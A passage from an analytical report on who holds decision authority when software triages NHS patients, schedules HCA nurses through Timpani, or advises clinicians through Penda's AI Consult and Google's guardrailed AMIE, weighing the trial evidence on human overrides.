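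Longer GP appointments also make the increase in output harder to explain. If every appointment had been extended from 10 to 15 minutes, providing 8% more of them would have taken 62% more clinical time. Presumably nurses, pharmacists and other staff took on more patients, or doctors saved time on triage and repeat visits. These may be real benefits of the system, but the total does not show how much each contributed.

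Some accounts of the evaluation also disagree about how much same-day appointments fell. *AI-powered triage boosts patient access* (Griffiths, 2024) gives a drop of 69%, which matches the fall from 62% to 19%, while Suwar gives 32%. Suwar also reports that overall patient satisfaction fell from 93% to 89%, although 73% of patients found the new system easier to use than the old one.

### From judging patients to setting rules

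Staff at the Groves still had a great deal of authority, but they used most of it before the patient made contact. A practice with this kind of system decides which answers count as urgent (within the supplier's protocols), how many slots to reserve for each outcome, and which requests a person must see.

A hypothetical example shows how much the number of slots can matter. A practice has 30 same-day slots, and one morning the software rates 40 requests as needing one. A GP who reads all 40 can pick the ten patients who are safest to leave until tomorrow. If nobody reads them and the slots go to whoever books first, the last ten patients to fill in the form have to wait. The practice could also tighten its rules until only 30 requests qualify. It could then report that every urgent patient got a same-day slot, even though the same ten people would still be waiting.

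The practice could avoid this with a rule for exceptions, such as one that sends any urgent request without a slot to the duty doctor. That would work only if the duty doctor had time to read these requests, so the practice would have to plan the rule and the rota together.

| Arrangement | Who can change the result for one patient | Who can change it for many |
|---|---|---|
| NHS Direct | The nurse, openly or by steering the software | Managers and the writers of the rules |
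| NHS 111 | A clinician, on calls that reach one | The writers of NHS Pathways |
| Suggestions in general practice | Whoever approves the request | The developer, and the practice through its labels and workflow |
| Smart Triage | Staff, if the request reaches them or they check the booking | The supplier and the practice, through rules and slots |

Patients have some power in all of these arrangements. They can phone back, go to A&E, or answer the questions differently the second time. Like the nurses who steered CAS, they may learn which answers lead to an appointment. People who are confident with forms will probably find this easier than people who are frightened or confused.

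### Triage in the NHS App

In July 2026, NHS England announced that it would speed up the introduction of AI triage in the NHS App. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* says the tool should reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and all users of the app by April 2028. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either directs the patient to a service, such as a pharmacy or A&E, or gives clinicians information to help them prioritise.

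The first trial took place at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients. NHS England reported 29% fewer people queuing on the phone. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* noted that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand had simply moved online, or whether the practice's total workload fell. Trust the Evidence's *Statistics, claims and AI*, a newsletter critical of the announcement, quotes the press office as saying the figure came from an internal comparison of phone data for December to April in successive winters.

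A shorter phone queue benefits anyone who has to phone. But the queue would probably shorten whenever patients could use an app instead, even if the app gave poor advice, so the 29% figure is a poor measure of triage quality.

For now, clinicians appear to have the final say. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) reports that in the pilot, a clinician reviewed the software's summary before the practice contacted the patient with next steps. UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients* reports that clinicians will review all the tool's advice during the trial and can override it. That commitment is easier to keep at one practice than across England, and NHS England also describes a route in which the tool itself directs the patient. If a clinician reviews that advice only after the patient has read it, any correction will have to reach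 the patient before they act on it.

Shaw and colleagues write that final decisions in AI-enabled triage remain subject to human review, and that fully automated triage is not widespread in the NHS. Smart Triage is a sizeable exception. According to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients*, it already lets more than a million patients book through the app. It is also unclear how the health service and the developer would divide liability for a mistake if software worked without human review. Shaw and colleagues plan to finish their evaluation of AI triage by the end of January 2027, when the tool should already be spreading, more than a year before the national deadline.

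### Speed, consistency and access

Automatic triage is easier to justify as a replacement for the 8am phone queue than for an attentive GP. A practice that gives its appointments to the first callers who get through uses no clinical judgement, so software that takes any account of symptoms may be an improvement. The software can also take requests at night and apply the same rules to every patient, whereas the nurses in the four NHS Direct centres applied them inconsistently.

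The health secretary, James Murray, also argued in LBC's *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app* that if people who are happy to use the app do so, staff have more time for those who prefer to phone. NHS England has promised to keep the existing routes open, which matters because, according to Pulse, only 49% of respondents to a Health Foundation survey were willing to use the new tool.

There is also a financial argument for AI triage. The research project behind PATCHS, another AI triage tool, estimated that 27% of GP consultations are avoidable and that potential savings exceed £700 million a year (NIHR ARC Greater Manchester, *Patient Automated Triage and Clinical Hub Scheduling system (PATCHS)*). The savings figure multiplies an NHS England estimate of £100,000 per practice for telephone triage, so it is a projection, not a measured saving from AI.

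### The patient who does not fit the form

The main danger is that nobody notices an unusual case. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a patient with abdominal pain who may have a gynaecological problem that belongs on a different questionnaire. A GP reading the request might notice this from a stray remark. Smart Triage's questionnaire has no free text, which makes notes quicker to read and automation simpler, but patients have nowhere to add such a remark. Dennis Reed of Silver Voices, a campaign group for older people, told UKNIP that people who are in pain or confused might also misreport their symptoms.

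Human review may not catch a triage error, since a busy receptionist may approve a wrong suggestion with one click. But with automatic booking, no one has a chance to notice the error until the appointment, which may be days later if the software has wrongly rated the patient as routine.

The evidence on how often this happens is weak. Shaw and colleagues cite accuracy figures of about 48% to 90% for digital symptom checkers, and say the comparison with human triage needs more research. Suwar reports that clinicians agreed with 95.82% of triage results from Visiba, another rule-based tool. In the other 4% or so, the tool could have rated the patient's urgency too high, which wastes an appointment, or too low, which could be fatal. Automation bias may also have raised the agreement rate if clinicians saw the tool's answer first.

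According to Health Tech World, the Groves evaluation assessed acceptability, implementation, effectiveness and health inequalities, but the results it lists do not include how many urgent patients the software rated as routine. The 70% fall in repeat appointments is mildly reassuring, because some patients sent to the wrong place would presumably have come back, although repeat appointments would not include patients who went to A&E instead.

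A registered study, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence triage in online consultations*, examines whether AI triage reduces delays for urgent online requests. It counts a request as urgent if the practice's staff say it is. This practical definition should show whether the software brings urgent requests to the front of the queue, but it will not identify patients whose urgency both the software and the staff missed.

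Practices could check a random sample of the requests rated as routine, as the Welsh dispatch desk could with its low-scoring calls, but the sample would have to be large. If one routine request in 500 is actually urgent, a sample of 100 has only about an 18% chance of including any. For a 95% chance, a clinician would have to read about 1,500 requests, which would take more than 12 hours at 30 seconds each. A group of practices could share that work, and could start with requests from patients who went to A&E within a few days of a routine rating.

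## Nurse scheduling by software at HCA Healthcare

A doctor can check a sample of online requests, and a nurse can question a sepsis alert, only if they are scheduled to work. At HCA Healthcare, a hospital company based in Nashville, Tennessee, software called Timpani drafts the nurses' schedules. The Mexican newspaper El Financiero reports that, according to HCA, more than 130 of the company's hospitals use it. HCA says its nursing leaders can change the schedules Timpani drafts, but a nurse at one of its hospitals says nobody there can.

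### Why a schedule is a clinical matter

A schedule determines which nurses are present, with what skills, and for how many patients. On a ward with 20 patients at night, five nurses can give each patient an average of 15 minutes an hour, while four can give only 12.

Drummond, a nurse at an HCA hospital, told the US Senate's health committee that decades of research linked heavy patient loads to errors, falls, pressure ulcers, longer stays and deaths. She was not a neutral witness, since she also accused HCA of deliberately understaffing her hospital. But HCA also accepts that staffing affects care, and it presents Timpani as a way to get the right mix of experience on each shift.

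That mix matters as well as the number of nurses. Charge nurses at St. Michael's use CHARTwatch's risk groups to assign the sickest patients to experienced nurses, which is possible only if experienced nurses are scheduled for that shift. Nurse scheduling software therefore affects who is available to handle a workload that depends partly on patient booking software such as Smart Triage.

A schedule can also be harder to override than an alert. A Duke physician who disagrees with a sepsis alert can reject it, but a nurse who thinks her shift is understaffed needs someone to find and pay another nurse.

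### How the software builds a schedule

Scheduling software commonly treats the schedule as a large set of yes-or-no choices. The variable x(n, s) is 1 if nurse n works shift s and 0 otherwise. A unit with 30 nurses and 60 twelve-hour shifts in a month has 1,800 of these variables, and the number of possible combinations has 542 digits, so no computer can try them all. One common method divides the schedules into groups and discards a group once the software can show that every schedule in the group is worse than one already found.

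Hard rules exclude most of the combinations:

- Coverage: the nurses on a shift, plus any places left open, must add up to the number the unit needs.
- Rest: x(n, s) + x(n, s + 1) can be at most 1, so nobody works two shifts back to back.
- Qualifications: x(n, s) is 0 if nurse n lacks the training for shift s.

The coverage rule has to allow open places because otherwise a unit with too few nurses would have no valid schedule at all. The software adds a penalty for each place it leaves open (an "open shift") and another for each request it refuses, then looks for the schedule with the lowest total. For example:

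total penalty = 10 × open shifts + 1 × refused requests

The weights of 10 and 1 are illustrative, not HCA's formula. With these weights, the software would refuse up to nine requests to avoid leaving one shift open, because 9 is less than 10. At ten refusals, the two options tie.

Filling one shift can affect several people. If the only available intensive care nurse works Saturday night, the rest rule prevents her from working Sunday morning. A colleague who had asked for Sunday off has to replace her, and someone else may have to cover the colleague's next shift. The table shows how the result depends on the penalty for an open shift.

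| Requests the software must refuse to fill the shift | Open shift costs 10 | Open shift costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fills it | Fills it |
| 5 | Fills it | Leaves it open |
| 9 | Fills it | Leaves it open |
| 12 | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |

Whoever chooses the weight therefore decides how many nurses' plans the hospital will disrupt to avoid being one nurse short. A high weight protects that night's patients but burdens the nurses, and it may harm later patients if tired nurses make mistakes or resign.

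The total number of refusals also doesn't reflect how they are divided among nurses. Nine nurses who each lose one day off add 9 to the total, as does one nurse who loses nine days. A designer can correct this by squaring each nurse's number of refusals before adding them up. The nine nurses would still add 9, but the single nurse would add 81, so the software would spread refusals more evenly.

The total can include spending in the same way. If hiring an agency nurse adds 12, the software will leave the shift open, because an open shift adds only 10. Managers can also lower the number of nurses the coverage rule requires. If they reduce it from five to four, a shift with four nurses no longer counts as short, although the ward still has 20 patients.

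The required number often comes from a forecast, which can repeat past shortages if it relies on records of the care nurses managed to give. Craig Cedotal, a children's cancer nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, similarly complained that the output of Epic's staffing software was "more a snapshot of what we've done" than a reflection of need. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘I don’t ever trust Epic to be correct’*, he said the software left out the hours nurses spend preparing and double-checking chemotherapy before a child arrives.

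### Timpani by HCA's account

According to HCA Healthcare, its innovation team asked clinicians in 2021 what caused the most friction in patient care. HCA's chief analytics officer says in Becker's Hospital Review's *The ‘immediate value’ of AI at HCA* that nursing leaders named staffing and scheduling as their biggest challenge. HCA then built the scheduling software Timpani with Palantir, a data-analysis company known for its work with American defence and intelligence agencies.

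Each nurse's profile lists the roles they can fill and the shifts they prefer. Timpani combines these profiles with forecasts of patient numbers to plan staffing 30 days ahead. According to MEDITECH's *Dr. Michael Schlosser, MD*, an article on an HCA executive, the schedule balances costs, patient demand and staff requests, and a nurse leader reviews it. HCA's description therefore includes the same factors as the illustration, though Timpani may combine them differently.

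HCA introduced Timpani at nine hospitals in 2023. It was in 50 hospitals when HealthTrust published *Leveraging data & technology for transformative healthcare solutions* and nearly 80 when the American Medical Association published *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*.

The clearest benefit HCA claims is the time managers save. They used to spend 10 to 20 hours a month on schedules and now spend one, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*. This leaves them more time for staff and patients, but it also limits how thoroughly they can review the schedule. On a unit of 30 nurses who each work three shifts a week, a month's schedule contains about 390 assignments, so one hour allows about nine seconds for each. A manager need not study every assignment, but she would need the software to flag the doubtful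 ones, such as a long run of shifts or a night with no experienced nurse.

HCA also says that nurses get 98% of their shift preferences, across millions of shifts a year. When Timpani was at nine hospitals, MEDITECH reported that they had honoured 98% of requests not to work a particular shift, which is a narrower measure. The newer figure may include milder preferences, which are easier to satisfy.

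Even if 98% of preferences are met, 20,000 in every million would be refused, and the refusals may fall unevenly. At that rate, 100 nurses making five requests each in a month would get ten refusals in total, which could mean one refusal each for ten nurses or all five requests refused for two nurses. The percentage also does not measure understaffing or long runs of shifts, since a nurse can work six shifts in a row without having asked for any of those days off.

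### What the nurses describe

The AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, published Wells and Park's report in November 2026. In the report, the fictional nurse Susan could find nobody to override her schedule. Some of the real nurses whose accounts informed the report said that Timpani had made them work six consecutive shifts. If each shift lasted 12 hours, that would be 72 hours in six days. The nurses also said that Timpani had ignored their requests for days off and, in one case, had left an intensive care shift severely understaffed.

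The researchers held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states between April and June, and a September workshop with about 60 nurses. All the participants belonged to the union National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell how common these experiences are, or whether they differ between for-profit, non-profit and public hospitals. HCA replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable way to measure Timpani's effects.

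HCA is right that the study cannot measure how often Timpani produces bad schedules. Focus groups can still reveal kinds of failure that do not show up in a company average, if the participants' accounts are accurate. Wells defends the method by arguing that independent research on these tools is scarce.

The participants and the publisher probably came to the study with doubts about hospital AI. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the union as one of the earliest and most forceful labour critics of workplace AI, though it does not reject the technology outright. The AI Now Institute's *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* argues that AI tools are "centralizing and obscuring decision making" in health care. HCA has its own interest in defending a system it has installed in more than 130 hospitals.

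Other nurses have made similar complaints. A month before the report came out, *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) described ignored preferences and staffing concerns at several HCA locations. The union also surveyed 256 nurses who use Timpani and said the results showed that the software made shifts more likely to be understaffed or to have the wrong mix of skills.

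Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse at HCA Florida Sarasota Doctors Hospital, said at a union protest in Tampa in December that her department began its shifts with fewer staff after Timpani arrived (WUSF, *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm*, 2026). She said the software also created partial shifts for agency nurses that brought them in when the department did not need them and left gaps at busy times, so patients waited longer. Palantir had earlier called the union's claims baseless and said its software helps hospitals get patients into beds sooner and prevents deaths.

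The survey and the protest add detail but little independent confirmation, because they came from the union whose members were in the focus groups. The union, which represents more than 10,000 nurses at 20 HCA facilities, was also starting contract talks at 18 of them, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026). Its members make up roughly a tenth of HCA's approximately 100,000 nurses.

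A human manager can also forget requests, assign six shifts in a row or give her friends the best weekends. Blaming Timpani for these problems requires knowing how often they happened before HCA began using it. Hollingshead compares the periods before and after, but she describes one department from memory, and HCA may have changed its staffing budget at the same time.

Wells and Park also disagree with hospitals and the federal government about why shifts go unfilled. They deny that there is a nursing shortage, pointing to more than 7 million licensed nurses in the United States, and blame hospitals for cutting costs. TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers*, however, cites a projected national shortfall of 63,720 full-time nurses in 2030. Some licensed nurses may not want hospital work at the wages on offer, so the 7 million figure does not rule out a shortage.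 If a hospital cannot recruit, better software can only spread the gaps more sensibly. If it has chosen to spend less, managers could reduce the gaps by paying for more staff, but software that treats the current budget as fixed will never suggest this.

### What could have gone wrong

Each complaint could come from a different part of a scheduling system. The possible causes below are inferences from how such software generally works, not findings about Timpani.

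| Complaint | Possible cause | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Six shifts in a row | No hard limit on consecutive shifts, or a limit of six or more | A stricter rule, or a manager who can remove one shift |
| Refused days off | A low penalty for refusals, or no qualified replacement | A higher penalty, a swap, or more staff |
| An understaffed intensive care shift | A low penalty for open shifts, a low coverage number, or late sickness | Another nurse on the day, and a review of the settings |
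| Partial shifts at quiet times | A forecast that misses the department's busy hours | A better forecast, or a manager who can move the hours |

A manager who can change individual shifts could fix some of these problems one at a time, but if a setting is the cause, the same fault will return next month and perhaps appear at other hospitals. Repairing every bad schedule by hand may also make a poor setting look harmless, because the final schedules will be better than the software's drafts.

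### Who can change a Timpani schedule

HCA says nurses can request changes and swap shifts in the Timpani app. Swapping gives nurses some control over their own time, but it cannot fix an understaffed shift because it only replaces one nurse with another.

Local managers' authority over schedules is in dispute. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom Wells and Park call Luke, said that nobody at his facility could change a published schedule. He said a team in Nashville controlled it and staff could contact the team only through the app. HCA responded that nursing leaders at its hospitals can modify or override schedules when patient care requires it.

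Both statements could be true. A senior leader at Luke's hospital may have permission to override the schedule, but the nurses may not know who that is. HCA's statement is also about patients' needs, and a nurse who wants a day off after five shifts may have trouble presenting her tiredness as a patient's need. In either case, Luke was in much the same position as Susan, because an override gives nurses little protection if they cannot find it.

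HCA's central office can affect every hospital at once. According to HCA, a data science manager at its headquarters oversees the team that develops Timpani. HCA says its own clinical and nursing leaders led the design, while Palantir supplied a development platform and engineers. If so, HCA has more control over Timpani than hospitals usually have over a sepsis model they buy from Epic, and less reason to blame a vendor for the software's settings.

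HCA also employs the nurses, so it can change the software and the work together, as joint optimisation requires. Duke did this with Sepsis Watch, but its developers and nurses were at the same hospital. An HCA nurse in Missouri who spots a bad rule has to get the attention of people in another state who have more than 100 other hospitals to consider.

HCA's public statements support local judgement. ASHE, a professional society for hospital engineers, quotes an HCA speaker, Fagin, as saying that the company involves frontline staff early and asks how to "enhance human decision making, not replace it". He also said the work was meant to reduce variance and make care more consistent. The Tavistock researchers wanted people to deal with variances close to where they arose, whereas a head office may try to prevent them with a uniform rule. A uniform limit on consecutive shifts would probably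 help Luke's colleagues, but assuming the same busy hours everywhere could leave Hollingshead's department short of nurses in the afternoon.

### What a working override would need

Nurses would first need to know whom to ask. Each unit could name one person, and a deputy for nights and weekends, who can change the schedule without approval from headquarters in Nashville. A hospital that keeps central approval could set a deadline after which the local decision stands, so that a nurse isn't still waiting for an answer when the shift begins.

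That person also needs a budget. She can give a tired nurse the day off by changing the schedule, but she may then have to pay overtime, hire an agency nurse or close beds. If only a finance department can approve these steps, she can choose which nurse has to work but can't add staff to the shift.

The software has to accept a manager's change without undoing it or creating a worse problem elsewhere. In the earlier illustration, an override is one more hard rule. If a manager gives a nurse Saturday night off, the software sets the variable for that nurse and shift to 0 and solves the schedule again. It also needs a penalty for each change to a published shift, because otherwise one day off could change everyone's shifts for the month. According to MEDITECH, HCA was planning to add generative AI to help with late adjustments and to notify nurses by text message. That could speed up the search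 for a replacement, but someone would still need permission to start the search.

Managers also have to be willing to disagree with the software, and nurses have to be able to complain safely. In the Black Book survey of 202 nurses, 59% used AI tools for staffing or acuity (how much care patients need), and 56% said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context, according to TechTarget. Marissa Lee, an HCA nurse and union president, told WGCU that Timpani was "incorrectly disciplining nurses", though she gave no example. HCA nurses in six states won some AI protections in their 2024 contracts, according to *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* in Becker's Hospital Review.

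The infusion centres at the University of California, San Francisco, where patients receive drugs by drip, have a simpler override. Software suggests a nurse for each patient, and the charge nurse accepts or rejects the suggestion. Marisa Quinn, the centres' director of nursing, credits the tool with lower burnout and higher satisfaction, but says leaders had to earn and keep the nurses' trust. The charge nurse works alongside the nurses she assigns, and if she rejects a suggestion, another nurse on the shift can take the patient. An HCA manager who rejects part of next month's schedule may have no spare nurse, so the San Francisco arrangement would not solve her main problem.

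Another option is self-scheduling, in which nurses choose their own shifts within agreed limits and a manager settles the gaps and conflicts. The composite miners in Durham did something similar with their rotation and had fewer absences than the conventional team, though not necessarily for that reason. Self-scheduling could favour whoever chooses first, much like the 8am phone queue at a GP practice. A ward could let nurses choose their shifts, then use software to find gaps and spread the unpopular shifts fairly.

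HCA could have tested these options as it introduced Timpani by comparing hospitals that had the software with those still waiting for it. Such a test would count open shifts, long runs of shifts and harm to patients, and record how often managers changed the schedule. Few changes could mean that the schedules were good or that managers could not change them. HCA could find out which by asking a manager at each hospital to change one published shift and timing how long it takes.

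## Language models that advise while a clinician decides

Language models, which learn from large collections of text and write text in reply, can give clinicians written advice on almost any case. A clinician who rejects this advice can usually carry on with her own plan, whereas a manager who rejects part of a Timpani schedule has to find another nurse. Two projects from July 2025 put the clinician's decision at different points. At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, a clinician examines the patient and makes a plan while software checks her notes. In an experiment by Google, software questioned the patient and drafted a plan, which a physician later edited and approved.

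### How AI Consult interrupts a visit

Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a one-year internship and often no senior colleague to ask. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, the tool Penda built to catch officers' mistakes.

The officer does not have to ask AI Consult for anything. Whenever she finishes one part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends her notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, along with a summary of Kenyan guidelines and some worked examples. The reply contains a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider:

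- Green appears as a tick and means the model found no problem.
- Yellow appears as a bell and means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or leave.
- Red appears as a pop-up and means a possible danger to the patient. The officer has to read and acknowledge it before she continues, but she can then leave her plan as it was.

Unlike the sepsis alerts at UC Davis, a red alert therefore compels the officer's attention but not her agreement.

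Much of the design work went into timing. An earlier version gave feedback only when officers requested it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also adjusted what counted as red. Missing vital signs stayed red, but early versions also turned red over gaps in the patient's history that no officer at a busy clinic would have time to fill.

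Penda changed the officers' work as well as the software. Some officers used to write their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicines. Coaches asked them to write during the visit, so that an alert could arrive before the decision took effect. This is joint optimisation, although Korom and colleagues do not use the term.

### Error rates with and without the tool

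From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The software ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which alerts those officers would have received. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had AI Consult.

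The error rates below are approximations calculated from the relative reductions that Korom and colleagues report and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Part of the visit | Error without AI Consult | Error with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

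The raters still found a treatment error in half of all visits where the officer had the tool. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error, so the standard was loose. The raters also judged the visits from notes. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so an officer who examined a patient as before but recorded more could have earned a better rating. This problem probably affects the figures for history and examination most. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

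Officers with AI Consult also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes for their colleagues.

### Coaching officers to respond to red

In the first month, the alerts hardly changed what officers did. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with at least one red alert unresolved. The rate started at 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts.

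Part of the problem was that replies often arrived too late to be useful, so engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. From March, Penda also appointed a respected officer at each clinic to promote the tool, offered individual coaching, and sent officers their own left-in-red rates with their rank among their peers. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. The faster software and the coaching came close together, so the study cannot show how much each contributed.

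Coaching got officers to use the advice, but it also counted against them when they rejected it. An officer who left an alert red because she had good reason to disagree was counted the same as one who had not read it. The raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last alert about the diagnosis stayed red, compared with 21% where it was green, so the colours were informative. But in more than half of the visits left in red, the raters saw no serious error in the diagnosis. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

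An officer who worries about her rank can follow advice she thinks is wrong, or reword her notes until the alert changes colour, much as nurses at NHS Direct steered their software. Korom and colleagues describe the rankings as encouragement and report no penalties. Penda had good reason to press officers to respond to alerts. During the first month, a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Nobody knows whether the officer saw them, because the alerts did not yet appear reliably. Penda could have a colleague review a few of each officer's unresolved alerts before ranking anyone, to keep pressure on inattentive officers without discouraging those who reject advice after careful thought.

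### The trial on patient outcomes

The first study found no significant difference in how patients felt afterwards. After eight days, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were no better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, answered the larger question of whether fewer errors on paper would lead to fewer failed treatments.

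A trial at 16 Penda clinics randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

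The odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool after adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures but does not mention that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

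The trial could reliably detect only a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one. An expert panel judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better when officers had the tool, but officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly to patients with fever or at diagnosing high blood pressure.

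Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to follow the advice. It therefore tested AI Consult with officers who were free to ignore it, which may be why the effect was modest. The model cost only four cents per patient to run, so even a small benefit could be worthwhile. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the research.

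### Google's model that may not give advice

Penda's software comments on a decision the officer has already begun to make. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the physician becomes involved after the AI's conversation with the patient has ended. The researchers adapted AMIE, a Google system for diagnostic conversations, to question patients without telling them what they had or what to do about it. They call this version guardrailed AMIE.

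A consultation goes through these steps:

1. One part of the system asks about the patient's symptoms and history. Once it has enough to form a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions to distinguish between them.
2. A second part checks every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, the system rewrites it, up to three times.
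3. The system summarises what it has heard and asks the patient to correct it.
4. A third part writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
5. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits whatever she likes, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The last step puts a physician in the loop, but she can do it hours later, so she and the patient do not have to be available at the same time.

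In the test, actors played patients in 60 written scenarios, performing each one three times by text chat. AMIE took the history once, and a clinician took it the other two times, either a physician with only a few years' experience or a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, these clinicians were not allowed to give advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

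| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters judged the overall result good | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

A language model scored the second row by comparing each diagnosis with the one in the scenario. Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 60% as long as a whole consultation by text had taken physicians in an earlier study.

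The comparison favours AMIE in several ways. The human clinicians had no training in taking a history by text without offering a diagnosis, and physicians in particular learn to take a history and diagnose at the same time. Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, say their study likely underestimates clinicians' abilities. The experiment also used actors following a script, so it did not measure whether the system would be safe for someone who is ill, frightened or inclined to leave things out.

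The physicians' edits are the most useful evidence on decision authority. In this experiment, letting reviewers change AMIE's diagnoses did not make them more accurate on average. Independent raters judged that the edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13. Edits to the early-career physicians' notes improved the diagnoses in 12. AMIE's first drafts were better, so they had fewer errors to correct and more correct content that an edit could make worse. Reviewers did reliably fix details that AMIE had invented, and some of their disagreements with the raters were about style or billing.

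The reviewers had little information besides the transcript. In interviews, several said the system gave them too few ways to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care. They could request a follow-up consultation, but they could not ask one more question before deciding.

Some commercial services already pair a chatbot with a clinician in other ways. Vedadi and colleagues describe K Health, where a chatbot takes the history and suggests diagnoses, and a licensed clinician reads the transcript and then deals with the patient herself. At Alan, another company, a general practitioner has to rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the replies or take over the conversation. K Health's clinician can gather her own information before deciding, but she has to spend time with every patient. Alan's doctor is closer to a human on the loop and has to be available during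 the conversation.

### Designs beyond accept or reject

In the most familiar design, the system makes a recommendation and the clinician accepts or rejects it. Researchers at the University of York worked with clinicians to develop alternatives and built prototypes that imitated an AI tool's output. Their project, Shared CAIRE, compared tools that show the clinician relevant information, tools that make concrete recommendations, and tools that deal with patients outside the consultation and leave the clinician to approve or veto the result later. The last kind resembles guardrailed AMIE.

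Clinicians preferred tools that highlighted relevant data, such as risk scores, without recommending a treatment, according to the University of York. The clinicians and the actors who played patients wanted clinicians to keep their autonomy and worried about what would happen when a clinician and a tool disagreed.

*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the same project, describes the problems with the familiar design, in which the clinician's role is reduced to quickly checking the software's conclusion. She remains legally accountable for that conclusion and has less opportunity to work out with the patient what the patient wants. A tool that only supplies information avoids some of these problems because the clinician still has to do the reasoning.

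Clinicians may not prefer what helps patients most, though. Copenhagen's dispatchers were free to reason for themselves and still missed cardiac arrests that the software had caught. Choosing which numbers to highlight also steers people, even without a recommendation.

AI Consult offers another alternative to accepting or rejecting a recommendation, because the officer makes her plan first and the model then comments on it. The order could matter, because a clinician who has already written down a diagnosis can compare it with the model's. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues tested both orders, with the AI's opinion coming either before or after the clinician's. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises the trial as finding that both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Neither clearly beat the AI working alone, which is a problem for the argument that clinicians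 should have the final say because this improves decisions.

### The argument that overrides lower accuracy

Earlier trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* describes two by Goh and colleagues that used GPT-4, a model from 2023. In the first, published in 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with their usual resources, although GPT-4 alone did very well in an exploratory comparison. In the second, from 2025, physicians made better decisions about patients' care with GPT-4 than without it, but they took longer and again did not clearly outperform the model alone. A review by Wang and colleagues found that clinicians assisted by language models did better on average than unassisted clinicians on several measures of diagnosis, but the studies differed greatly and had a substantial risk of bias.

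Together, these trials are fair evidence for giving clinicians the model's advice, but weaker evidence for letting them reject it. If physicians who have seen the model's answer do no better than the model alone, their changes to that answer are not improving it on average.

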